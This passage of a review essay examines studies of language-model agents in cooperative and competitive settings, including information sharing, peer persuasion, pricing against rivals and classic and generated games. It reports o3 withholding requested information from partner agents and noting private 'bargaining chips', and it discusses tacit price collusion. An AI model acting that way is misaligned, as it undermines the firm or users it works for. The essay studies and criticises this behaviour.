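| Model | Agents do everything | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

The last column is the closest to a solo score. Its correlation with the first column is about 0.55, but most of that correlation comes from the two lowest-scoring models, which fail at both. Of the other six, the three best at the near-solo task (GPT-5-mini, o3 and o3-mini) all finish behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 when the agents have to rely on one another. Being able to do the work seems necessary but far from sufficient for a good group result.

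o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It plainly understood the game, since it reached 95% once software did the answering. When it had to answer others, it sent what they asked for only about 60% of the time. That does more damage than it sounds, because if each of four pieces arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive at the first attempt only 13% of the time. The agents also wrote private notes before acting. A search for phrases about withholding information or gaining leverage found them in 39% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", in a game with nothing to bargain over. When the researchers paid senders $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task, o3's output nearly tripled to 100 tasks.

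The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker, although Yadav and colleagues put it in the same group. It did much worse when software requested information on its behalf than when it had to make its own requests. With automatic requests, it also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it already had all the pieces, down from 95%, and failing to submit finished work is not a way of withholding information. Perhaps the number of automatic requests confused it. Only 0.1% of its notes contained language about withholding. Those notes may describe different behaviour, though, because the appendix lists an average of 27 tasks for o3-mini in the runs used to analyse notes, compared with 103 in the main experiment.

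GPT-5-mini is harder to classify. Its output rose by 99% when the instructions spelled out the best policy, and by 75% with the bonus. If selfishness had been the only problem, the bonus should have raised output more than the instructions did.

o3's habit of holding information back until it gets something in return would be sensible in many real negotiations. Its mistake was to see a strategic setting where there wasn't one. A firm choosing an agent to haggle with suppliers might even want that habit, provided it stops when the agent is dealing with the firm's own warehouse.

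### Who persuades whom

An agent that works well alone can also fail in a group by giving in to others too easily. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily one model abandons its judgment when another disagrees. Two models separately label the same text, for example as sarcastic or literal, and each gives a reason. If they disagree, one of them, the judge, sees the other's label and reason and decides again. The researchers repeated each round ten times to estimate how much seeing the other model's answer raised the judge's probability of choosing that model's label. The influence score runs from 0, if the judge never switches to the other model's label, to 1, if it always does.

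The study tested seven models that anyone can download, with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The tasks were detecting sarcasm, judging the sentiment of a statement, and answering yes-or-no common-sense questions. Most influence scores were above 0.5.

Models that were more certain when tested alone tended to be more easily swayed in groups, with a rank correlation of 0.61 across the models and tasks. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer on all ten attempts for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, but it was the most susceptible model, with an average score of 0.89. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B varied its answers on 58% of the same texts and was the least susceptible, at 0.28.

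One likely reason is that "certainty" here only measures how consistently a model repeats its answer. Gemma 27B gave 92% of the sarcasm texts the same label every time, although the true labels were split almost evenly. It had a default answer, and a model may repeat such an answer every time yet have few grounds for defending it against a reasoned objection.

Model size did not reliably predict persuasiveness either. Larger models were more persuasive on average, but most of that advantage came from pairs in which both sides were the same model. When large and small models from the same family were paired, the small Llama and Gemma models persuaded the larger ones at least as well as the reverse, but the small Qwen model did not. I would not put much weight on the contrast between identical and mixed pairs, though, because two copies of a model can disagree only about texts on which that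 model's answers vary, so the two kinds of pair argued about different texts.

Scores varied about twice as much with the choice of judge as with the choice of persuader. The reasons given also affected the results. When the researchers swapped the two sides' labels and explanations, both GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 70B gave more weight to the ones GPT-OSS had written, whichever side presented them.

The models in this experiment had nothing to gain by persuading each other, and a model should change its answer when the other is right. Reconsidering answers improved accuracy mostly on sarcasm, the hardest task, and generally reduced it on sentiment. A purchasing agent is in a worse position because a seller chooses its explanations to influence the buyer. The models were also compressed versions of fairly small ones, and each pair had only one exchange, so the scores may not carry over to today's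 leading models. Still, a firm that checks only whether its agent answers consistently when alone has not tested whether a supplier can persuade it to change its answers.

### Pricing with and without a rival

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, test solo economic skill and behaviour towards a rival separately. Their three solo tasks each last 100 periods, and the model has to learn how its surroundings work by trying things:

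- In procurement, it spends a budget on equipment whose usefulness it doesn't know.
- In scheduling, it matches workers to tasks so that no worker and task would both rather have each other than the match they got.
- In pricing, it sets prices for up to ten products while demand shifts in a regular pattern.

The scheduling task involves preferences, but they are fixed and nobody acts on them, so all three tasks are single-agent. Among models released between May 2024 and November 2025, newer ones generally scored higher on all three.

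For behaviour that has no single right answer, Fish and colleagues use what they call litmus tests. In one of these, two agents sell competing products for 300 periods and each tries to maximise its own profit. The score places their average price on a scale from the equilibrium price, at 0, to the price that maximises their joint profit, at 1:

score = (average price − equilibrium price) / (joint-profit price − equilibrium price).

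In the lamp market, where these two prices are $46.67 and $60, an average price of $55 would score about 0.62.

The researchers also test each model's competence by removing the rival and checking whether the model finds the most profitable price. In tests that ended in March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both passed all three of these solo runs. With a rival present, they settled at quite different prices, with Claude scoring 0.42 and GPT-4o scoring 0.71. Three pass-or-fail runs are a coarse test, however, and on the hardest version of the solo pricing task, Claude earned 59% of the best possible profit while GPT-4o earned 47%. These are old models, but the design is good because the solo and competitive tests are so similar.

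The litmus score does not show which model is the better strategist. High prices benefit sellers at their customers' expense. The researchers also could not simply reward each day's best response, since a seller can earn more over many periods by not undercutting. Studies focused on pricing examine whether such high prices amount to collusion.

### Writing down the rules

Code world models separate knowledge of a game's rules, which the language model writes as a program, from skill at playing, which comes from a search algorithm. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the programs, then played the programs and search algorithm together against Gemini choosing its own moves.

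1. Gemini receives the rules in English and the records of five games between players who moved at random.
2. It writes a program that lists the legal moves, works out what each move leads to, and calculates the payoffs.
3. Other software replays the recorded games through the program and returns any mismatch to Gemini for repair. This continues until everything matches or Gemini has used up its attempts.
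4. During play, the search algorithm simulates 1,000 continuations before each move and favours the moves that turned out well.

If some information is hidden, as in poker, Gemini also writes a function that guesses a hidden state consistent with what the player has seen.

Lehrach and colleagues tried this on ten games, including four they invented so that they could not have been in Gemini's training data. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches against each opponent. A player forfeits if it makes an illegal move or fails to produce a valid one in time.

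| Game | Won–lost against Gemini | Of these, forfeited by Gemini | Won–lost against the same search with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5–0 | 0 | 0–0 |
| Connect four | 200–0 | 3 | 97–103 |
| Backgammon | 200–0 | 200 | 15–185 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (new) | 182–17 | 0 | 125–75 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200–0 | 189 | 67–60 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166–26 | 16 | 17–10 |
| Hand of war (new) | 68–118 | 16 | 51–133 |

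The other three games have numerical payoffs. The program did better than Gemini on average in a small version of poker and in a bargaining game, and won by a wide margin at gin rummy. Lehrach and colleagues count their method as winning or tying nine of the ten games, all but Hand of war.

Gemini lost some of those games by forfeit, including every game of backgammon and nearly every game of generalised chess and gin rummy. The players did not receive a list of legal moves, so these results show that Gemini had trouble following the rules and reveal almost nothing about its strategy. At gin rummy, the program's own version of the rules was wrong about a quarter of the time, but it still won because Gemini kept forfeiting. Connect four, generalised tic-tac-toe and Quadranto are better evidence about Gemini's strategy, since it mostly made legal moves there and still lost.

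An accurate model of the rules did not guarantee good play either. Lehrach and colleagues describe their program and the search with the true rules as similarly strong, but at backgammon the program lost 185 of 200 games, even though it had predicted more than 99.9% of the test positions correctly. The cause isn't obvious, though a search that looks many moves ahead could often run into rare errors.

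In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small neural network inside the generated programs, always against an opponent that moved at random. The program for Connect Four reproduced the rules correctly in every test. The trained network beat the random player almost every time, but it lost all 200 games against the search algorithm and won only 2 of 100 when it moved second against Gemini. It had practised under the correct rules but had learned to beat an opponent that played differently from these two.

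The bargaining game is closest to trade. In the main version, Gemini can see the hidden information in the recorded games while it writes the program, but not during play. The program averaged 8.85 points to Gemini's 4.02. In a stricter version, the recorded games leave out what the other player knew, and the program led by only 7.05 to 6.47. Real suppliers rarely publish their lowest acceptable price after a deal, so the stricter version is the better guide to negotiation.

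Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, tried to teach the same skill to a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters. They first trained it on correct programs for 23 games, then rewarded it for code that passed automatic checks. On seven other games, its average score rose from 47% to 53%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o. The small model earned most of its points for code that was complete and ran without errors. It scored only 14% on following the game's actual rules and 5% on handling hidden information. Serapio and colleagues did not have the programs play, so the improvement is only in writing rules, and there is no evidence yet about winning games.

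### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A test of whether solo ability carries over should change only whether the other parties make their own choices. The office game comes closest to this. Its tasks, directory and number of rounds stay the same whether software or other agents do the answering, so little else could explain o3's fall from 95% with software to 17% with agents. Vending-Bench Arena adds rivals, a shared street and a private email channel all at once, which makes any difference in scores harder to explain.

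The players also need the same information in both versions. A solo pricing agent that sees only its own sales has a different problem from one that also sees a competitor's price, even before the competitor acts strategically. In the bargaining game, withholding one kind of information from the training records removed most of an advantage that could have been mistaken for negotiating skill.

The number of rounds can change how two models compare. In ten rounds of the office game, DeepSeek-R1 completed 76 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 77, but over twenty rounds DeepSeek completed little more than half as many as Gemini.

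Scoring is the hardest to hold fixed, because the best possible result depends on what the others do. Suppose two models run the lamp shops and both keep their price at $60, earning $1,600 a week each. Either could earn $1,800 by cutting its price while the other stayed at $60, so each scores 89% against that benchmark. But a shop can earn at most $1,429 from a rival that always makes its best response, and against that benchmark the same behaviour scores 112%. An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by writing the rival's pricing rule, since the highest possible profit is then known, but the result will apply only to rivals that follow that rule.

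## Experiments with textbook games

Economists have long studied strategic behaviour by having volunteers play simple games for small sums of money. Researchers now give language models the same games. They describe the rules and payoffs in words and ask the model for a choice. If the game has several rounds, they add each round's result to the description and ask again. They compare the model's choices with the game's equilibrium or with the choices people made. As van Duijn and colleagues note, most of these studies tested models on scripted prompts, without the tools and extra reasoning steps that a deployed agent may have.

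### From turn-taking to reasoning models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated two-option games against one another, simple programmed strategies and people. The models did well in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, which reward self-interest. They did badly in games that require coordination, such as the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If each person values an evening together at 10 at their own favourite event, 7 at the other's, and an evening apart at nothing, taking turns gives each an average of 8.5. The models were poor at taking turns, even though they could predict their partner's next move. Asking them for that prediction before they chose improved their play, so they had been failing to use what they could predict.

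Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, found a jump in ability with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. One of their three games was the beauty contest. Eleven players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. Someone who expects the others to reason that way picks 22. A player who reasons k levels deep picks

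50 × (2/3)^k,

which approaches the equilibrium of zero as k grows.

Kader and Lee had three standard models and three reasoning models play the game 100 times each. The reasoning models went at least one to two levels deeper on average than the standard models. Beforehand, all six had answered questions about the rules correctly and chosen well when told the other players' numbers, so the weaker models understood the game but predicted the other players poorly. The two groups weren't completely distinct, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model, also reasoned more deeply than people usually do in this game. Kader and Lee expect the groups to become less distinct as developers train standard models on text written by reasoning models.

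The player who reasons most deeply does not always win. In Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment, people's first guesses clustered near 37. Two thirds of that is about 25, so a player who worked out the equilibrium and picked zero would probably lose. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) found that models left to themselves limit their depth of reasoning and form different expectations about human and AI opponents. A guess of 20 may therefore reflect a low opinion of the other players' reasoning, and an experiment that records only the guess can't distinguish this from a failure to reason further.

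### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Most early studies compared a few models on a few games, which makes it hard to separate a model's general tendencies from its response to a particular game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games set self-interest against the good of the group, as the prisoner's dilemma does. The rest cover coordination, auctions, bargaining, trust, fairness, risk and depth of reasoning. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes this information. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, which change from match to match, so that a word like "cooperate" can't influence the choice.

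Each type of game has its own measure. For the ten dilemmas, it is the share of rounds in which the model cooperates, and for coordination games, the share in which the two players' choices match. Affonso compares how much models differ on each measure using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean. It was only 0.06 for coordination, where every model scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and 0.11 for depth of reasoning. Competitiveness scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

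Affonso also measured how models react to the other player's last move, and what they do when the end of the game removes any chance of punishment. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the model cooperated.

| Model | All rounds | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
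| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays much like tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Gemini 3 Pro does something similar until the last round, when it always defects. GPT-5 Nano hardly reacts to the other player at all. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after the other player defected (22%) than after the other player cooperated (14%), which would give an opponent who noticed it good reason to defect.

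These habits change between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. Affonso mistakenly warns that a firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get an agent that defects 33 times as often. The 33-fold change is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. By the study's own figures, GPT-5 Mini defects slightly less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, which could still hurt a firm that relies on its suppliers' goodwill.

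The 48-fold figure is also hard to interpret because the two models at the extremes faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each. Claude's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-5 Nano's. If Claude had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates but faced GPT-5 Nano's mix of moves, it would have cooperated in roughly 0.31 × 92.8 + 0.69 × 4.5 ≈ 32% of rounds. This calculation overcorrects, since opponents were partly reacting to GPT-5 Nano's own defections. How often each model cooperated after its opponent did, 93% for Claude and 2% for GPT-5 Nano, is a better measure of the difference between them.

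The finding that models converge on competitive skill is less secure. One of the six coordination games is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player tries to avoid a match, so a high score there isn't a sign of skill. One of the five games that measure depth of reasoning also has faulty published rules. Players ask for between 11 and 20 dollars, and both get what they ask for if the requests add up to 20 or less, which is impossible because the lowest total is 22. Otherwise the lower request wins. The study gives the equilibrium as 15 each, but a player could then ask for 14 and win outright. Under these rules, the only equilibrium is for both to ask for 11.

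### Forecasting a model from a few tests

A firm can't run thousands of trials on every new model release. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and developed a method that needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast a model's behaviour in other scenarios. The forecasts had an average R² of 0.51, and the best reached 0.70.

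R² compares the forecasts with a crude alternative, which is to predict the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

An R² of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average every time. With an R² of 0.51, 49% of the squared error remains, so the typical error is √0.49 = 0.7 times as large as when predicting the average. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, predicting the average would typically be off by 30 points, and these forecasts by 21. At the best R² of 0.70, the typical error would be about 16 points.

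That is a useful result for ten short tests. It should be enough to rule out a model that nearly always defects, but not to choose between two models that behave fairly similarly. The figure also comes from game-theoretic scenarios, so a firm whose agent negotiates by email would be extrapolating to a different kind of task.

Cuhel and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" shifted the behavior of different models in opposite directions. A firm that has tuned its negotiating agent's instructions for one model therefore can't assume they'll work with another.

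Another of their experiments is relevant to the lamp shops discussed earlier, which could keep prices high without communicating if both ran the same model. Models in the study cooperated more when they inferred that the other player's choices would match their own, which is why they seemed to treat copies of themselves specially. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs in this way. Tacit cooperation of this kind might therefore also arise between agents from different developers.

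### High-stakes stories and changes to the rules

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced points and letters with stories about dangerous situations. They had GPT-5.1 write scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks, using the structure of six classic games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same decision. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits. The current version has 1,535 scenarios, down from 2,009 in an earlier one.

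The main score is how often a model, playing against a copy of itself, reaches the outcome with the highest total payoff. Across 15 models, the average was 61%. It was 77% in the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves, and 47% in the prisoner's dilemma. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When different models played each other, average scores were 6 points lower, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

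Cobben and colleagues then changed the presentation without changing the games. Adding numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories reduced the share of best joint outcomes by 10.6 points and raised equilibrium play by 7.7 points. With only the numbers and no story, models chose the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma 91% of the time. Many models are therefore more selfish when a situation looks like a game theory exercise. This affects how to interpret the studies in this section, since most of them present something that looks exactly like an exercise. A real purchasing agent faces something between a story and an exercise, because it sees prices but no table of the supplier's payoffs.

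In pure coordination games, where the players only need to pick the same option, success fell by 10.5 points when the researchers randomised the order of the options. Some of the original success had come from both copies of the model picking whatever was listed first.

The researchers also tested five changes to the rules on six models, by adding text to the scenario:

- The players exchange messages that bind nobody.
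- They sign a binding contract.
- They sign a contract with penalties for breaking it.
- They make payments to each other that depend on what both do.
- A trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each.

All five raised the average score from its baseline of 62%, by between 3 points for binding contracts and 31 points for the mediator. The mediator may have succeeded partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and a recommendation in the prompt resembles an instruction. In a real market, both principals would first have to trust the mediator.

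In chicken, the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 38% with binding contracts and to 26% with messages. A model that learns the other driver will swerve does best by going straight, but if both models learn this about each other, they collide. A better world model would not have prevented the collision, because each model made a best response to what it was told.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

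If reasoning models are better at working out what pays, they might also be worse at working together. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game. Seven copies of a model each receive 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. An agent that contributes c_i when the total contribution is C ends up with

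(20 − c_i) + 1.6C/7

if all seven share one pot. Each token contributed returns only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to its owner, so keeping everything pays best individually. But if everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens instead of 20.

Before contributing, agents choose whether to join a group that allows rewards and fines or one that does not. Members of the first group receive another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and fines. Spending one token on a reward gives the recipient one token, while spending one on a fine takes three from the recipient. Free-riding here means contributing five tokens or fewer.

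| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (%) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7 | 43.7 |
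| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69 | 39.8 |

Every standard model contributed more than every reasoning model. The researchers based the game on an experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used fines more than rewards, whereas all the models used rewards more. The models' written explanations fit their choices. For example, o1-mini wrote that nothing in the group without sanctions enforced cooperation, so contributing zero would maximise its own payoff.

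The table only weakly supports the title's claim that reasoning makes models free-ride. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the gap could reflect how OpenAI trained them. The prompt also gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini's free-riding was partly a guess about what the experimenters wanted.

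Newer comparisons of models from the same developer find that reasoning has little effect on cooperation. In Affonso's ten dilemmas, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds without extended thinking and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated more than its standard model V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. Thinking increased depth of reasoning in all three pairs. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of social dilemmas, likewise found that reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Gemini performed about equally well. Affonso's public goods games had no fines or rewards, so they don't exactly replicate the earlier experiment. Still, the free-riding seems more likely to have come from how OpenAI trained a few models than from reasoning itself.

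### When defecting is a mistake

Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma counts as a success in a study that scores equilibrium play and as a failure in one that scores total welfare. Neither score measures whether the agent did well for its principal, which depends on what the opponent does.

In Affonso's standard version, each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The table below shows what three simple strategies score over ten rounds.

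| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 9 |

Defecting in every round is the equilibrium of the ten-round game, by the same backward reasoning that applied to the vending machines, but it earns less than half of the points available against a tit-for-tat opponent. GPT-5 Nano's near-total defection was therefore a poor response to many of its opponents, and it had ten rounds of evidence to learn from. The third strategy resembles Gemini 3 Pro's and does well against both opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates in the last round, which loses it two points each time it faces a cooperative opponent. That loss may be worthwhile for a firm that will negotiate with the same supplier again next year.

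Unlike cooperation rates and equilibrium scores, a score based on payoffs against several opponents with known rules, as suggested for the lamp shops, would reward an agent for working out which opponent it faces.

### Recalling the answer or working it out

These games are so famous that the models may be recalling solutions, or data on how people played, from their training. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this is because the game is simple or appears so often in training data.

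In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found a pattern that looks like recall. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters play a ten-round public goods game. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as they see others holding back. Contributions from models of every size stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but did not defect in a round explicitly marked as the last. Teo concludes that they retrieved a level of cooperation suited to the type of game and stuck to it, without updating their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end. However, these models are fairly small and old, and Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 54% to zero in the last round is what we would expect from backward reasoning.

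One reply is to disguise the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never mentions prisoners to the model, which chooses between blue and yellow. The disguise is thin because it keeps the payoffs, which make the game recognisable. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested how well disguises work for tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns to claim numbers from a magic square, a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum. Models often named tic-tac-toe in their reasoning. They did so much less often in a harder number version and in a version told as a story, yet their performance stayed largely the same. This is decent evidence that they were working out their moves, although they also made mistakes in a game that children master.

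A second reply is to make the environment too varied for a stock answer. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against classic strategies. According to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*, the seven tournaments involved more than 30,000 decisions, and the models knew the probability that the game would end after each round. The best strategy depends on that probability and on who else is playing, so no player could simply look it up. Gemini adapted to changing conditions, while OpenAI's models were consistently more cooperative. A year later, Affonso found that OpenAI's newest small models ranked last for cooperation, another sign that these rankings quickly go out of date.

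The sharpest test is to change a game's payoffs so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) does this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject an offer of 37 that it should accept in the original. A model is responding to the payoffs if it switches to rejecting 37, and repeating the familiar answer if it still accepts. Because a model playing against itself might never make an offer that reveals this difference, the paper also presents every model with the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points.

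Even a model that passes this test may behave differently when the wording changes. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens in the public goods game and reached mutual cooperation in 84% of the prisoner's dilemma stories in GT-HARMBENCH, but it cooperated in only 20% of rounds in Affonso's neutrally worded dilemmas. Harsher opponents can't explain the drop, because the model cooperated even less often after the other player had cooperated. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 Mini were 66% in the stories and 6% in the neutral games. The experiments also differ in the number of rounds and the partners, so wording is only one possible cause. Still, a firm that relied on any one of these studies would have badly misjudged how the same model behaves in another, which is a good reason to test agents on many newly generated games instead of a few famous ones.

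## Experiments with newly generated games and unfamiliar partners

A model cannot recall the solution to a game that did not exist when its developer trained it. To make many such games, researchers use procedural generation, in which a program assembles each game at random from a stock of parts. A model can still apply general knowledge to a new game, such as how bluffing works, and tests of strategic generalisation are meant to measure this ability.

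### Who writes the games

In an early study, *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write the rules and code for 1,000 two-player games. In one of them, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 25, and any number that isn't prime also gives points to the rival. The researchers trained a small neural network on each game by self-play and saved copies during training. They kept a game only if one copy could beat another more than 80% of the time, then tested language models against the losing copy so that every opponent was beatable. Standard models such as GPT-4o won fewer than 10% of their games, while the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 won 31% to 36%.

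Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed the checks, and they were not representative of the original collection. Combat games made up 31% of the original games but 9% of those that passed, probably because their winning conditions are harder to program. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. Models that had to write each game from scratch made many errors, and the researchers kept 474 of more than 2,000 candidates.

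In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) instead used an ordinary program to generate what they call generalised betting games. These are two-player zero-sum card games with hidden hands, and they include the simplest forms of poker.

1. The program draws the cards in the deck, the size of the hands and the order of betting at random.
2. It links betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to peek at cards into a sequence, with conditions that decide what happens next.
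3. Each part comes with its own rule text, which the program joins into a rulebook.
4. Two random players play the game 2,000 times, and the program rejects it if it works badly.

The program rejects a game if random players need more than ten moves each on average, or if one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. It also rejects a game if more than 40% of its conditions are almost always or almost never true, if more than 20% of its phases hardly ever occur, or if some branch can never occur. The program tried 12,351 starting numbers, called seeds, and accepted 2,000 games. Anyone with a game's seed and the saved settings can rebuild it.

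The models played from 50 rulebooks assembled this way, 34 of which left out or misstated some detail, such as whether a prize card was random. One programming error also affected about 1% of matches. When Shadarevian and colleagues replayed a sample of matches with corrected rules, no model moved more than one place in the ranking.

### A sample game

Seed 4643 produces a game with eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. The players, Alice and Bob, start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards each.

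Some hands then let a player secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets a look only if all her cards are of the same suit, which happens in 14% of deals. Bob also gets one if he holds two clubs, so he gets a look in 57% of deals. In the first betting round, a player can bet any number of chips.

If nobody folds and both players have more than 3 chips left, a second round follows. Before it, each player may peek at a random card in the other's hand, at a 50% risk of paying a chip. Both players then draw a card, which empties the deck. Each now holds four of the eight cards and can work out the other's hand. The peek is therefore worthless, because nobody bets between the peek and the draw.

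If either player holds a pair after the betting, the two can move a few more chips by simultaneously choosing Press, Hold or Bluff. If Alice has a king, each player may also swap a random card with the other. The higher total wins the pot, but each king loses 3 points and a pair of jacks gains 3. A player who relies on poker habits will overvalue its hand, because a king is worth only as much as a ten and two jacks beat two queens by 25 points to 24.

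### What makes a game hard

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game on five scales, which they call complexity axes:

- State space is the number of different situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale.
- Temporal contingency is how much the comparison between a player's options changes with how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- Opponent dependence is how much that comparison changes with who the opponent is.
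- Information is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account when it plans.
- Precision is how much a player loses by choosing a neighbouring action instead of the best one, such as betting 4 chips when 5 would be best.

They calculated all five from simulated play between simple strategies, without using any results from language models.

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most, so its definition deserves a closer look. For one decision, let Q(a, c) be the chip lead a player can expect after action a if the hidden cards and later play turn out as c. The variation in Q has three sources:

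V_total = V_action + V_luck + V_interaction.

The first term is large if some actions are better on average, and the second is large if some deals are good whatever the player does. The third is large if the best action in one future is bad in another. Temporal contingency is V_interaction / V_total, averaged over the decisions that arise in play. If betting always earns 2 chips more than checking, the interaction is zero, however lucky the deal.

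The name is a little misleading because hidden cards count as part of c. The paper acknowledges that a game consisting of one guess about a hidden coin toss would get the highest possible score, although it requires no planning.

### The tournament

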